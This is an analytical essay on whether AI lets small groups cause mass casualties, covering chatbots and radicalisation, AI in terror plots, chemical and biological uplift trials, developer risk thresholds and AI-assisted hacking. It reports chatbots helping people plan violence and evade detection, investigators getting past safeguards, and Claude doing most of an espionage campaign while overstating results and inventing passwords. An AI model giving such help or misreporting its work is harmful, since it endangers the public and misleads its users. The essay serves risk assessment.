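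The rarity of such people is only partly reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million wants mass death and would act on it, or 800 people worldwide. If one in 100,000 of them could make a suitable weapon, the expected number of capable attackers would be 0.008, so there would almost certainly be none. If AI raised that share to one in 100, the expected number would be eight, even if no more people wanted mass death than before.

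AI Impacts' point about AI replacing willing helpers applies to small plots too. Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that an individual acting alone would find a world-ending attack much harder than several people working together. If each recruit has a 10% chance of going to the police, a plot that needs ten recruits has a 35% chance of avoiding betrayal, and a plot that needs two has an 81% chance. An AI system that did the work of eight recruits would remove most of that obstacle, and it would help the people whose aims are too extreme to attract followers.

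A company that runs a chatbot can do some of an informer's work by watching for dangerous conversations, but not when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Broekaert and Clarke found Islamic State supporters discussing this advantage on the group's own chat server, where one wrote that a local model would not pass questions to companies "that may report you to the feds".

This means the sceptics' evidence, which describes what terrorists did with the tools of 2023 to 2026, is a better guide to ordinary terrorism over the next few years than to what a lone extremist might do with much more capable AI. None of this shows that current systems can replace a team of biologists.

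### Can AI create the motive?

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed the plan with a chatbot called Sarai, which he regarded as his girlfriend. He was convicted of treason. The attacker in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, also discussed violent thoughts with a chatbot, ChatGPT, which did little to challenge them, according to *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (Associated Press, 2026).

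CSIS thinks AI's greatest social effect may be on radicalisation. People have usually entered extremist movements through friends, relatives or a persuasive recruiter. A chatbot can partly fill that role, since it answers questions, confirms grievances and is available at any hour to someone who has nobody else to talk to. It also costs a movement almost nothing to run.

The opposing argument is that radicalisation is a social process that is hard to automate. People filter what they read through their existing beliefs and the people around them, and most of those who see extremist material reject it. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-made propaganda had enlarged the Islamic State's audience, brought in more recruits or led more people to violence. They add that even a handful of new or newly motivated supporters could have serious consequences. An effect that small would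 be very hard to detect.

Individual cases can't settle whether chatbots make people violent. As chatbots become part of daily life, violent people will use them along with everyone else, so a disturbing chat log doesn't show that the chatbot caused the violence. Better evidence would come from comparing rates of later violence among similar people who did and did not confide in a chatbot.

Chatbots might also talk people out of violence. For *Killer Apps*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers working with CNN posed as teenagers planning violence and questioned ten chatbots in November and December 2025. The chatbots offered usable help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Anthropic's Claude discouraged it 76% of the time, so the low average reflects how companies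 had built their products rather than a fixed property of the technology. Later models may behave differently.

AI could also create motives for violence even in people who never talk to it. In *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) cites research on grievances over lost jobs and social isolation, and on new targets such as data centres and the heads of AI companies. Such anger would usually lead to attacks on particular people and buildings, but it might also add to the small number of people who share the American bomber Ted Kaczynski's wish for industrial civilisation to collapse.

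AI may well add to the number of violent people, but the evidence for this is thin, and there is even less evidence that it adds to the number who want thousands dead. A school attacker and someone trying to start a plague may both hate society, but very few people move from the first aim to the second.

### AI in conventional attacks

ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports a sharp rise in such use. The documented cases involve guns, knives and explosives.

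The help that chatbots gave varied. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police, according to ASIS International. In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan. CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet alleging that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) describes chat logs from the Tumbler Ridge case, quoted in a court filing, in which the chatbot helped the attacker avoid discovery. CCDH reports that eight people were killed and at least 25 injured, and that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police.

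The risk that AI adds differs between these cases. An attacker doesn't need a chatbot to stab a classmate, but a first-time bomb maker may gain a lot from patient instruction. According to ICCT, members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, told Cambridge University researchers that they used chatbots to make their explosives more powerful and improve their tactics. Safeguards do not reliably block such help. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users obtained it from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

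Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that attacks like these are the most likely form of AI-assisted terrorism and that AI companies neglect them while focusing on plagues and nuclear bombs. It compares the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by its count, with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. The Oklahoma bombers had military training and a much larger and more complex device. If AI can supply that kind of knowledge, more attacks could be as deadly as theirs. The piece is persuasive about which attacks are most likely, and terrorists with conventional weapons already kill thousands of people every year.

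But a bombing that kills 168 people is still far below the threshold for catastrophic misuse. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that the Islamic State's West African branch killed 384 people in 92 attacks in 2025, up from 20 attacks the year before. At about four deaths per attack, killing 10,000 people would take some 2,400 attacks. The rise in attacks also doesn't prove that AI helped, since an insurgency can grow for many other reasons.

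Advice alone cannot make conventional weapons kill on the scale of a pandemic, because explosives don't copy themselves as a contagious germ does. A larger bomb needs more explosives, and someone has to buy, store and move them, which gives the police more chances to notice. AI can help a bomber waste less material and choose a more crowded target, but it can't supply more explosives.

A conventional attack could still cause a catastrophe if governments responded by going to war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists could attack a nuclear-armed state and plant evidence implicating a rival state. They consider this possible when tensions are high but very unreliable, because the outcome would depend on decisions the terrorists do not control.

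## Does AI help small groups make chemical or biological weapons?

Anyone planning a chemical or biological attack has to plan it, acquire materials, produce the agent and deliver it. AI can advise on all four stages, but an attacker needs more than advice to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and get the product to a target. Small groups have mostly failed at delivery in chemical attacks and at production in biological ones.

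Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international expert panel's conclusion that general-purpose AI can write laboratory instructions, help work out why an experiment failed and answer technical questions. The table compares this help with the work that remains physical. The comparison is a judgement based on the historical cases.

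| Stage | What AI advice can do | What stays physical in a chemical attack | What stays physical in a biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Collect and explain published knowledge, compare options | Very little | Very little |
| Acquisition | Explain what a project needs | Getting chemicals in bulk | Getting a dangerous strain, and a laboratory to work in |
| Production | Give instructions, suggest why a step failed | Handling poison safely, in quantity and at high purity | Hands-on skill, and checking that the product is dangerous |
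| Delivery | Help with logistics | Reaching many people with enough of the agent | The same, unless the germ spreads from person to person |

### Chemical weapons

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported an experiment with their own AI software for finding new drugs. The software proposes molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those likely to be toxic. When they changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

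*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer drug research, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool for designing medicines. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the experiment did not test whether they were as toxic as predicted.

Predicting a toxic molecule is also only an early step toward making a weapon. The prediction may be wrong, especially for structures unlike those in the software's training data. If it is right, a chemist still has to find a way to make the molecule in bulk from obtainable ingredients, and survive the work. The product then has to remain stable in storage and during release, and reach people in a harmful dose. A toxicity score doesn't show whether any of this is possible. A small group would also need a well-equipped laboratory and a great deal of time to find out which of the many candidates worked.

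Small groups already have enough known poisons to choose from. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which German chemists discovered in the 1930s, but the cult struggled to make it well and disperse it. A more toxic molecule might have helped somewhat, since a smaller amount would do the same harm, but the cult would still have had trouble making and dispersing it. A state with chemists, factories and test sites could do more with a list of more toxic molecules than a cult could.

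A chatbot's help with known agents is probably a bigger concern than new molecules. Written advice may also help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones, as Danzig's account of Aum suggests, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety document published with the model in September, includes ratings by specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. Two of the chemistry experts rated the help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it zero, meaning that its information was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. The ratings are weak evidence because the experts were few and disagreed widely.

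Researchers have studied biology much more closely. Anthropic made biological weapons a major early focus of its tests because of their potential consequences.

### Harm that stops and harm that spreads

A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches. If one release harms ten people, harming ten thousand takes roughly a thousand times as much agent, or a much better way of dispersing it. Larger amounts are harder to make, hide and move, which is why the deadliest chemical attacks have come from governments with aircraft and rockets.

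A contagious germ multiplies inside each person it infects, so the size of an outbreak depends far more on how well the germ spreads than on how much of it an attacker releases. Epidemiologists describe this spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each patient infects. In a hypothetical outbreak, an attacker infects ten people. If R is 2, about 20,000 people have caught the disease after ten rounds of infection. If R is 0.8, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases. In a real epidemic, R falls as people become immune or avoid each other.

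Most biological agents that attackers have tried don't spread easily from person to person. Anthrax rarely does, and toxins can't multiply. Aum worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin, so even if its programme had been competent, the harm would have been limited, as in a chemical attack, by how much it could produce and disperse. Only contagious pathogens could cause unbounded harm, and most terrorists have reason to avoid them.

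The same amount of AI help could therefore do far more harm with biological weapons than with chemical ones. If AI doubled the number of successful chemical attacks by small groups, deaths would probably rise by tens or hundreds. Doubling a very small chance of a deliberate pandemic could raise expected deaths by far more, even though an attack would remain unlikely.

### Tests of written plans

The early uplift studies measured how well people planned an attack on paper. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, reported a study in which teams played attackers. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI's study of the same year, which Walsh reanalysed, tested GPT-4 with 100 participants, half with doctorates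 in biology and half students.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models much weaker than today's. By 2025 Anthropic was getting a different result, in an experiment described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps. *Dual-Use Risk*, an online teaching page, puts the uplift at 2.53-fold.

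That is a large effect, but the groups were small enough for a few strong participants to shift the average, and the trial covered only planning, the stage where a chatbot should help most. Anthropic treated the evidence as a reason for caution and added safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial by Google DeepMind or Meta at the time.

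### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the production stage comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether chatbots helped beginners do the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and most were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use chatbots before the assignment, so that the groups would start out equal.

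Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks, starting with measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a stock list that also contained irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

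Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could easily arise by chance. The results were more consistent when Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Chatbots apparently helped people start the tasks and get further through them, but didn't help many more people finish.

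The chat logs help explain why. Chatbots could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes in the genetic sequence analysis and the choice of materials needed to assemble DNA. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

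A lack of tacit knowledge was a less consistent obstacle than people often assume. More than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. The other core tasks were harder than expected.

### What the null result rules out

A non-significant result can mean that AI has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps to distinguish the two. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

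This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not make novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at these tasks, but poor evidence against a doubling. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Under both sets of figures, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate, which is inside the interval. The main surprise was how few people in either group succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

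At the top of the interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, roughly the same ten-percentage-point increase that Righetti's scenario assumes among science and engineering graduates. But synthesising a virus like influenza would be much harder than the trial's tasks, so the trial is not evidence that the models of 2025 had brought about that scenario.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. If a gain of that size multiplied across three tasks, completing the whole sequence would become nearly three times as likely. But the model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.3 times as likely, again with a wide range. One possible reason is that people who are good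 at one laboratory task tend to be good at the next, so help at each step raises the chance of completing the sequence by less than multiplication implies, but nine successes are too few to tell.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker must do. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a single project. Completing them all would still leave someone far from having a weapon. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, as Aum did, and could learn to use the tools better than the participants did, since two fifths of the AI group never showed a chatbot a picture of their work. However, the people who used the chatbots most did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have improved the results.

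The trial also relied mostly on older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Better software can fix some of the errors that held participants back, such as incorrect DNA sequences, and the researchers mention newer biology tools that make far fewer mistakes in analysing sequences.

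### How developers rate their newest models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team working on a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

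Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1, a model of similar ability, had passed the CB-1 threshold, and applied the safeguards as a precaution. A CB-1 rating therefore does not mean Anthropic found that the model has enabled novices to build weapons.

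Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the Fable version, which has strong biological safeguards, is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to the Mythos version. Anthropic again judged the model to be below CB-2. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents as they appear, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and quotes the results of an exercise in which participants used the model for a demanding research task. In one scenario, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

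Yet no submission has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model cited studies that were only loosely relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. It made the work faster, but the plans it produced were still mostly impractical. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of testing would predict a sudden jump in ability, and asks what score would have crossed the threshold.

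Mythos 5.1 had shown similar strengths and weaknesses. Biology experts who tested it gave its help a median score of two out of four, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Science graduates at Anthropic used it to try to design a new or enhanced agent, but graders rated their plans only marginally feasible because some practical details were missing. In a peaceful exercise, teams of biologists had 16 hours with the model to devise a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of teams that included plant disease specialists from that of teams of general microbiologists, though the specialists noticed a few technical problems that the model had missed.

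Outsiders have questioned how firm such ratings are. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that Anthropic's decision rests mostly on exercises with human participants, and so depends on the judgement of a small number of people. Anthropic has also reworded the higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to refer to help for expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and now requires that a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading the new wording sets a higher bar, so a model that falls below it might have come closer to meeting the old one.

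OpenAI has its own scale. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) treated a product that could browse the web and run code as having High capability in biology and chemistry. High corresponds roughly to CB-1, since it concerns meaningful help for novices with known threats. The next level is Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate tests for High and Critical.

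### Do written tests predict success in a laboratory?

Models have outscored human experts on written biology tests for some time. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, where experts average 0.22. But such scores don't translate directly into laboratory success. The models in the 2025 trial had also beaten experts on written tests, yet they made little measurable difference to novices' laboratory work.

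Hong and colleagues' explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language and supply all the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. The tests of Mythos 5.1 support this. Testers who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, some of them off by a factor of ten or more, while testers without that knowledge tended to carry the mistakes forward. Written tests may therefore be a poor measure of how much a model could help a novice, though a reasonable one of how much it could help a biologist.

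Anthropic plans to retire a test in which the model designs pieces of viral DNA, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically.

The opposing argument is that written tests still measure something an attacker needs, because nobody can make a virus without knowing what to do. The International AI Safety Report states that AI "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm" (quoted in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*). Without doing any physical work, models may also get better at asking a beginner for missing details, checking their own advice and interpreting photographs of an experiment. The gap between test scores and laboratory results in 2025 may partly reflect how people used those models, which could change quickly.

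Laboratory automation could also narrow the gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. The laboratory was simulated, so the test can't show how the model would cope with contaminated samples or faulty equipment. But if AI could run real laboratory machines reliably, an attacker would no longer have to do some of the production work that the table lists as physical.

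According to Inside Privacy's summary, the International AI Safety Report found substantial uncertainty about how much AI's abilities raise the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to producing chemical or biological weapons. The trials leave the same uncertainty. They measure parts of planning and production, but none measures how hard it is for a small group to obtain a dangerous strain or set up a laboratory unnoticed. If those obstacles still stop small groups, even much better advice would have little effect on the number of attacks.

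### Why trained scientists may gain most

A biologist with a laboratory job already has manual skills, equipment and a plausible reason to order materials. Such a person may lack knowledge of a neighbouring specialism, and the expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 could fill that gap. Novices lack more of the physical requirements, so more obstacles remain even with better advice. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a biologist who worked in a laboratory.

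Specialised software may widen the difference. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reviews the risks of models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences, rather than mainly on text. Scientists have used these models to design working proteins that don't exist in nature and whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Their predictions can also replace some trial and error in the laboratory. A novice could do little with their output, but a capable team might use them to make a pathogen more harmful than any it could otherwise obtain, which would raise the possible death toll as well as the chance of success.

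Trained users are also harder for an AI company to screen, because much dangerous research looks like ordinary research. Partly for this reason, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Such filters help only where a company applies them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its filter coverage and revised an earlier, more favourable assessment of the risk.

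Known cases of misuse have involved scientists. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). WDBO, an American radio station, reports that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. The company selected the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show how common such requests are. A request for help with dangerous research also doesn't prove that the person wanted to use the result as a weapon.

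## What has AI changed in hacking, where skill is the main barrier?

Hacking is the clearest test of the claim that AI widens access to destructive technology. A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, but no laboratory, dangerous strain or plutonium. Hacking tools cost almost nothing to copy, so one expert's work can equip thousands of people. Because the work consists of reading code and sending commands, AI can carry it out as well as advise on it. Lack of skill has kept most people out, so if AI lowers that barrier, the effect should appear in hacking first.

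A hacker who attacks software directly has to find a flaw in it, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Many attackers avoid both tasks by stealing a password or tricking an employee.

### From advice to action

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes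 reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

The campaign succeeded against only a handful of its targets. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The hackers mostly used ordinary security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because a well-resourced, state-backed group ran it and could presumably have hired more hackers instead.

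The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) noted that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks was growing. Much of it came from AI companies, which see only what people do with their own products.

Better evidence about weaker attackers came in the autumn. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on September 25. Over the next few weeks the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per target and $50 per breach. More than 90% of the attempts failed, but that hardly matters at $4 each. Aum Shinrikyo, by comparison, spent years and a great deal of money on a few failed biological attacks. The case shows one person attacking on a scale that used to take a team,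 but it doesn't prove that a beginner could do the same, because nobody has said publicly how skilled this hacker was.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and could combine several flaws into one attack. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model, including up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

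In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, called the model a step up and reported significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. But Quinn reports that the Institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one score and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

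The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Better AI may explain only part of this rise, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In the clearest test of this, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used piece of software for transferring data that other AI tools had already checked. AISLE, a security company, also claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but this is weaker evidence because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in a large program.

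The jump in exploits is probably the more important result for misuse. An attacker needs both a flaw and a way to use it, and if earlier models were already good at finding flaws, writing exploits was more likely to be the step that held attackers back. Attackers don't always need a new flaw, because many organisations take weeks to repair public ones. The same skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves programmers from chasing false alarms.

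Withholding one model could not prevent AI hacking in general. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models released throughout 2025 already had sophisticated hacking skills. The hacker who breached 100 companies used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, which were available to ordinary customers.

October 2026 showed how much website security depends on fast repairs. On October 21 the security company Wiz disclosed serious flaws, about ten years old, that it had found with the help of AI in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to Global Rift's *"Black October" Shows How AI Is Changing the Economics of Hacking* (2026), the head of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, said that attempts to exploit the flaws rose from thousands to millions within hours. Several European governments took some of their websites offline as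 a precaution. In Lake's *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (2026), the computer scientist Junfeng Yang says AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit but has not yet sped up defence. Repairs are slow because programmers have to test each one and every affected organisation has to install it. Yang thinks the imbalance could be temporary, since AI may learn to install repairs automatically.

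### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement. Many people described the theft as an AI attack, so it is a useful case for working out how to judge AI's contribution.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises Binance's account of the attack. In June, an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malicious software instead. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and the rest of the team. They also used fake job interviews to get malicious files onto employees' machines. On October 20, they used an internal Binance AI tool to help them get into two more engineers' computers.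 They emptied the wallets nine days later.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new part of the Binance hack was the use of the company's internal AI tool (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said every other step was a classic technique and "none of it required a model." Companies now give AI tools broad access to their systems to make the tools useful, and an intruder who takes over such a tool may gain that access too. In the formula that calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, this AI increased the victim's vulnerability without making the attacker more skilled.

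Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, gives AI a larger role. According to Global Rift, Zhao said that the attackers did months of work in a day by using AI to analyse parts of Binance's source code. Zhao has some reason to make the thieves look formidable, since the company he founded had just lost billions, although he also admitted that Binance could have prevented the theft. Segal sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, and so also has a reason to stress fake interviews. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, but this claim about their general habits doesn't establish what they did at Binance.

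The speed of a theft is poor evidence of whether the hackers used AI, because ordinary software can also move money quickly. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no sign that AI agents carried out the attack, but infers from its pace and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets that the hackers had at least improved their methods with AI. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves switched to a new wallet every 25 seconds, and that a co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought they were probably using conventional automation under human supervision.

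Segal's and Zhao's accounts are compatible, because AI may have sped up the theft even if the hackers did not need it. The hackers' own record is the best guide to what they could have done without AI. In 2025 North Korean hackers used similar methods to steal about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit. The Binance theft was about four times as large, but Binance is also a much larger target. The public evidence does not show that AI made the Binance theft possible, but AI may have saved the thieves months, and a group that needs less time for each theft can attempt more of them.

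### More attacks or worse ones?

The theft was part of a wave of incidents that security companies call "Black October". The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims recover, ran out of staff on October 29. Its chief executive said it turned away as many companies in one day as in the first half of the year. Several of the 16 companies Reuters surveyed reported two to five times their usual number of cases. Some ransomware gangs, which lock victims' data and demand payment, also had more victims than they could handle. This suggests that human labour was limiting the attackers too.

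Broader figures show a smaller change. Global Rift reports that the security company Rapid7 counted 41% more incidents, mostly minor ones, while serious breaches held steady. Two others, Sophos and Huntress, saw no change in the number of breaches. The companies have different customers, so these results don't necessarily conflict. A small emergency-response firm can run out of staff after a few large cases, and one bad month is not enough to establish a trend.

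The evidence supports "cheaper and faster" best, "more" fairly well, and "worse" only a little. Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the average loss from a North Korean cryptocurrency theft rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. But a few enormous thefts can dominate such an average, and the increase alone does not show that AI caused it. After hackers, apparently using AI, broke into several government departments that autumn, Canada's cyber security agency said that many of the techniques were familiar but that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly.

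### Why the losses are in money

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence launched against Ukraine in June 2017, is among the most destructive cyberattacks on record. The hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself from machine to machine, spreading around the world within hours, and scrambled their data beyond recovery. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Yet nobody has linked NotPetya to large numbers of deaths. It wiped office computers, and people could often carry on without them. At Chernobyl, workers measured radiation by hand until the monitoring system came back.

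Attacks on power grids have had a similar limit. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. A year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Even far longer blackouts have not been catastrophes as defined here. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power in freezing weather, some for days. Some independent estimates are several times higher but still under a thousand.

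Cyberattacks now most plausibly kill people by disrupting hospitals, where delays in treatment can be fatal. Health economists at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021, counting only those on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Killing 10,000 people this way would take at least 150 times as much harm, probably in a much shorter time, because hospitals can divert patients to nearby hospitals unless those are down too.

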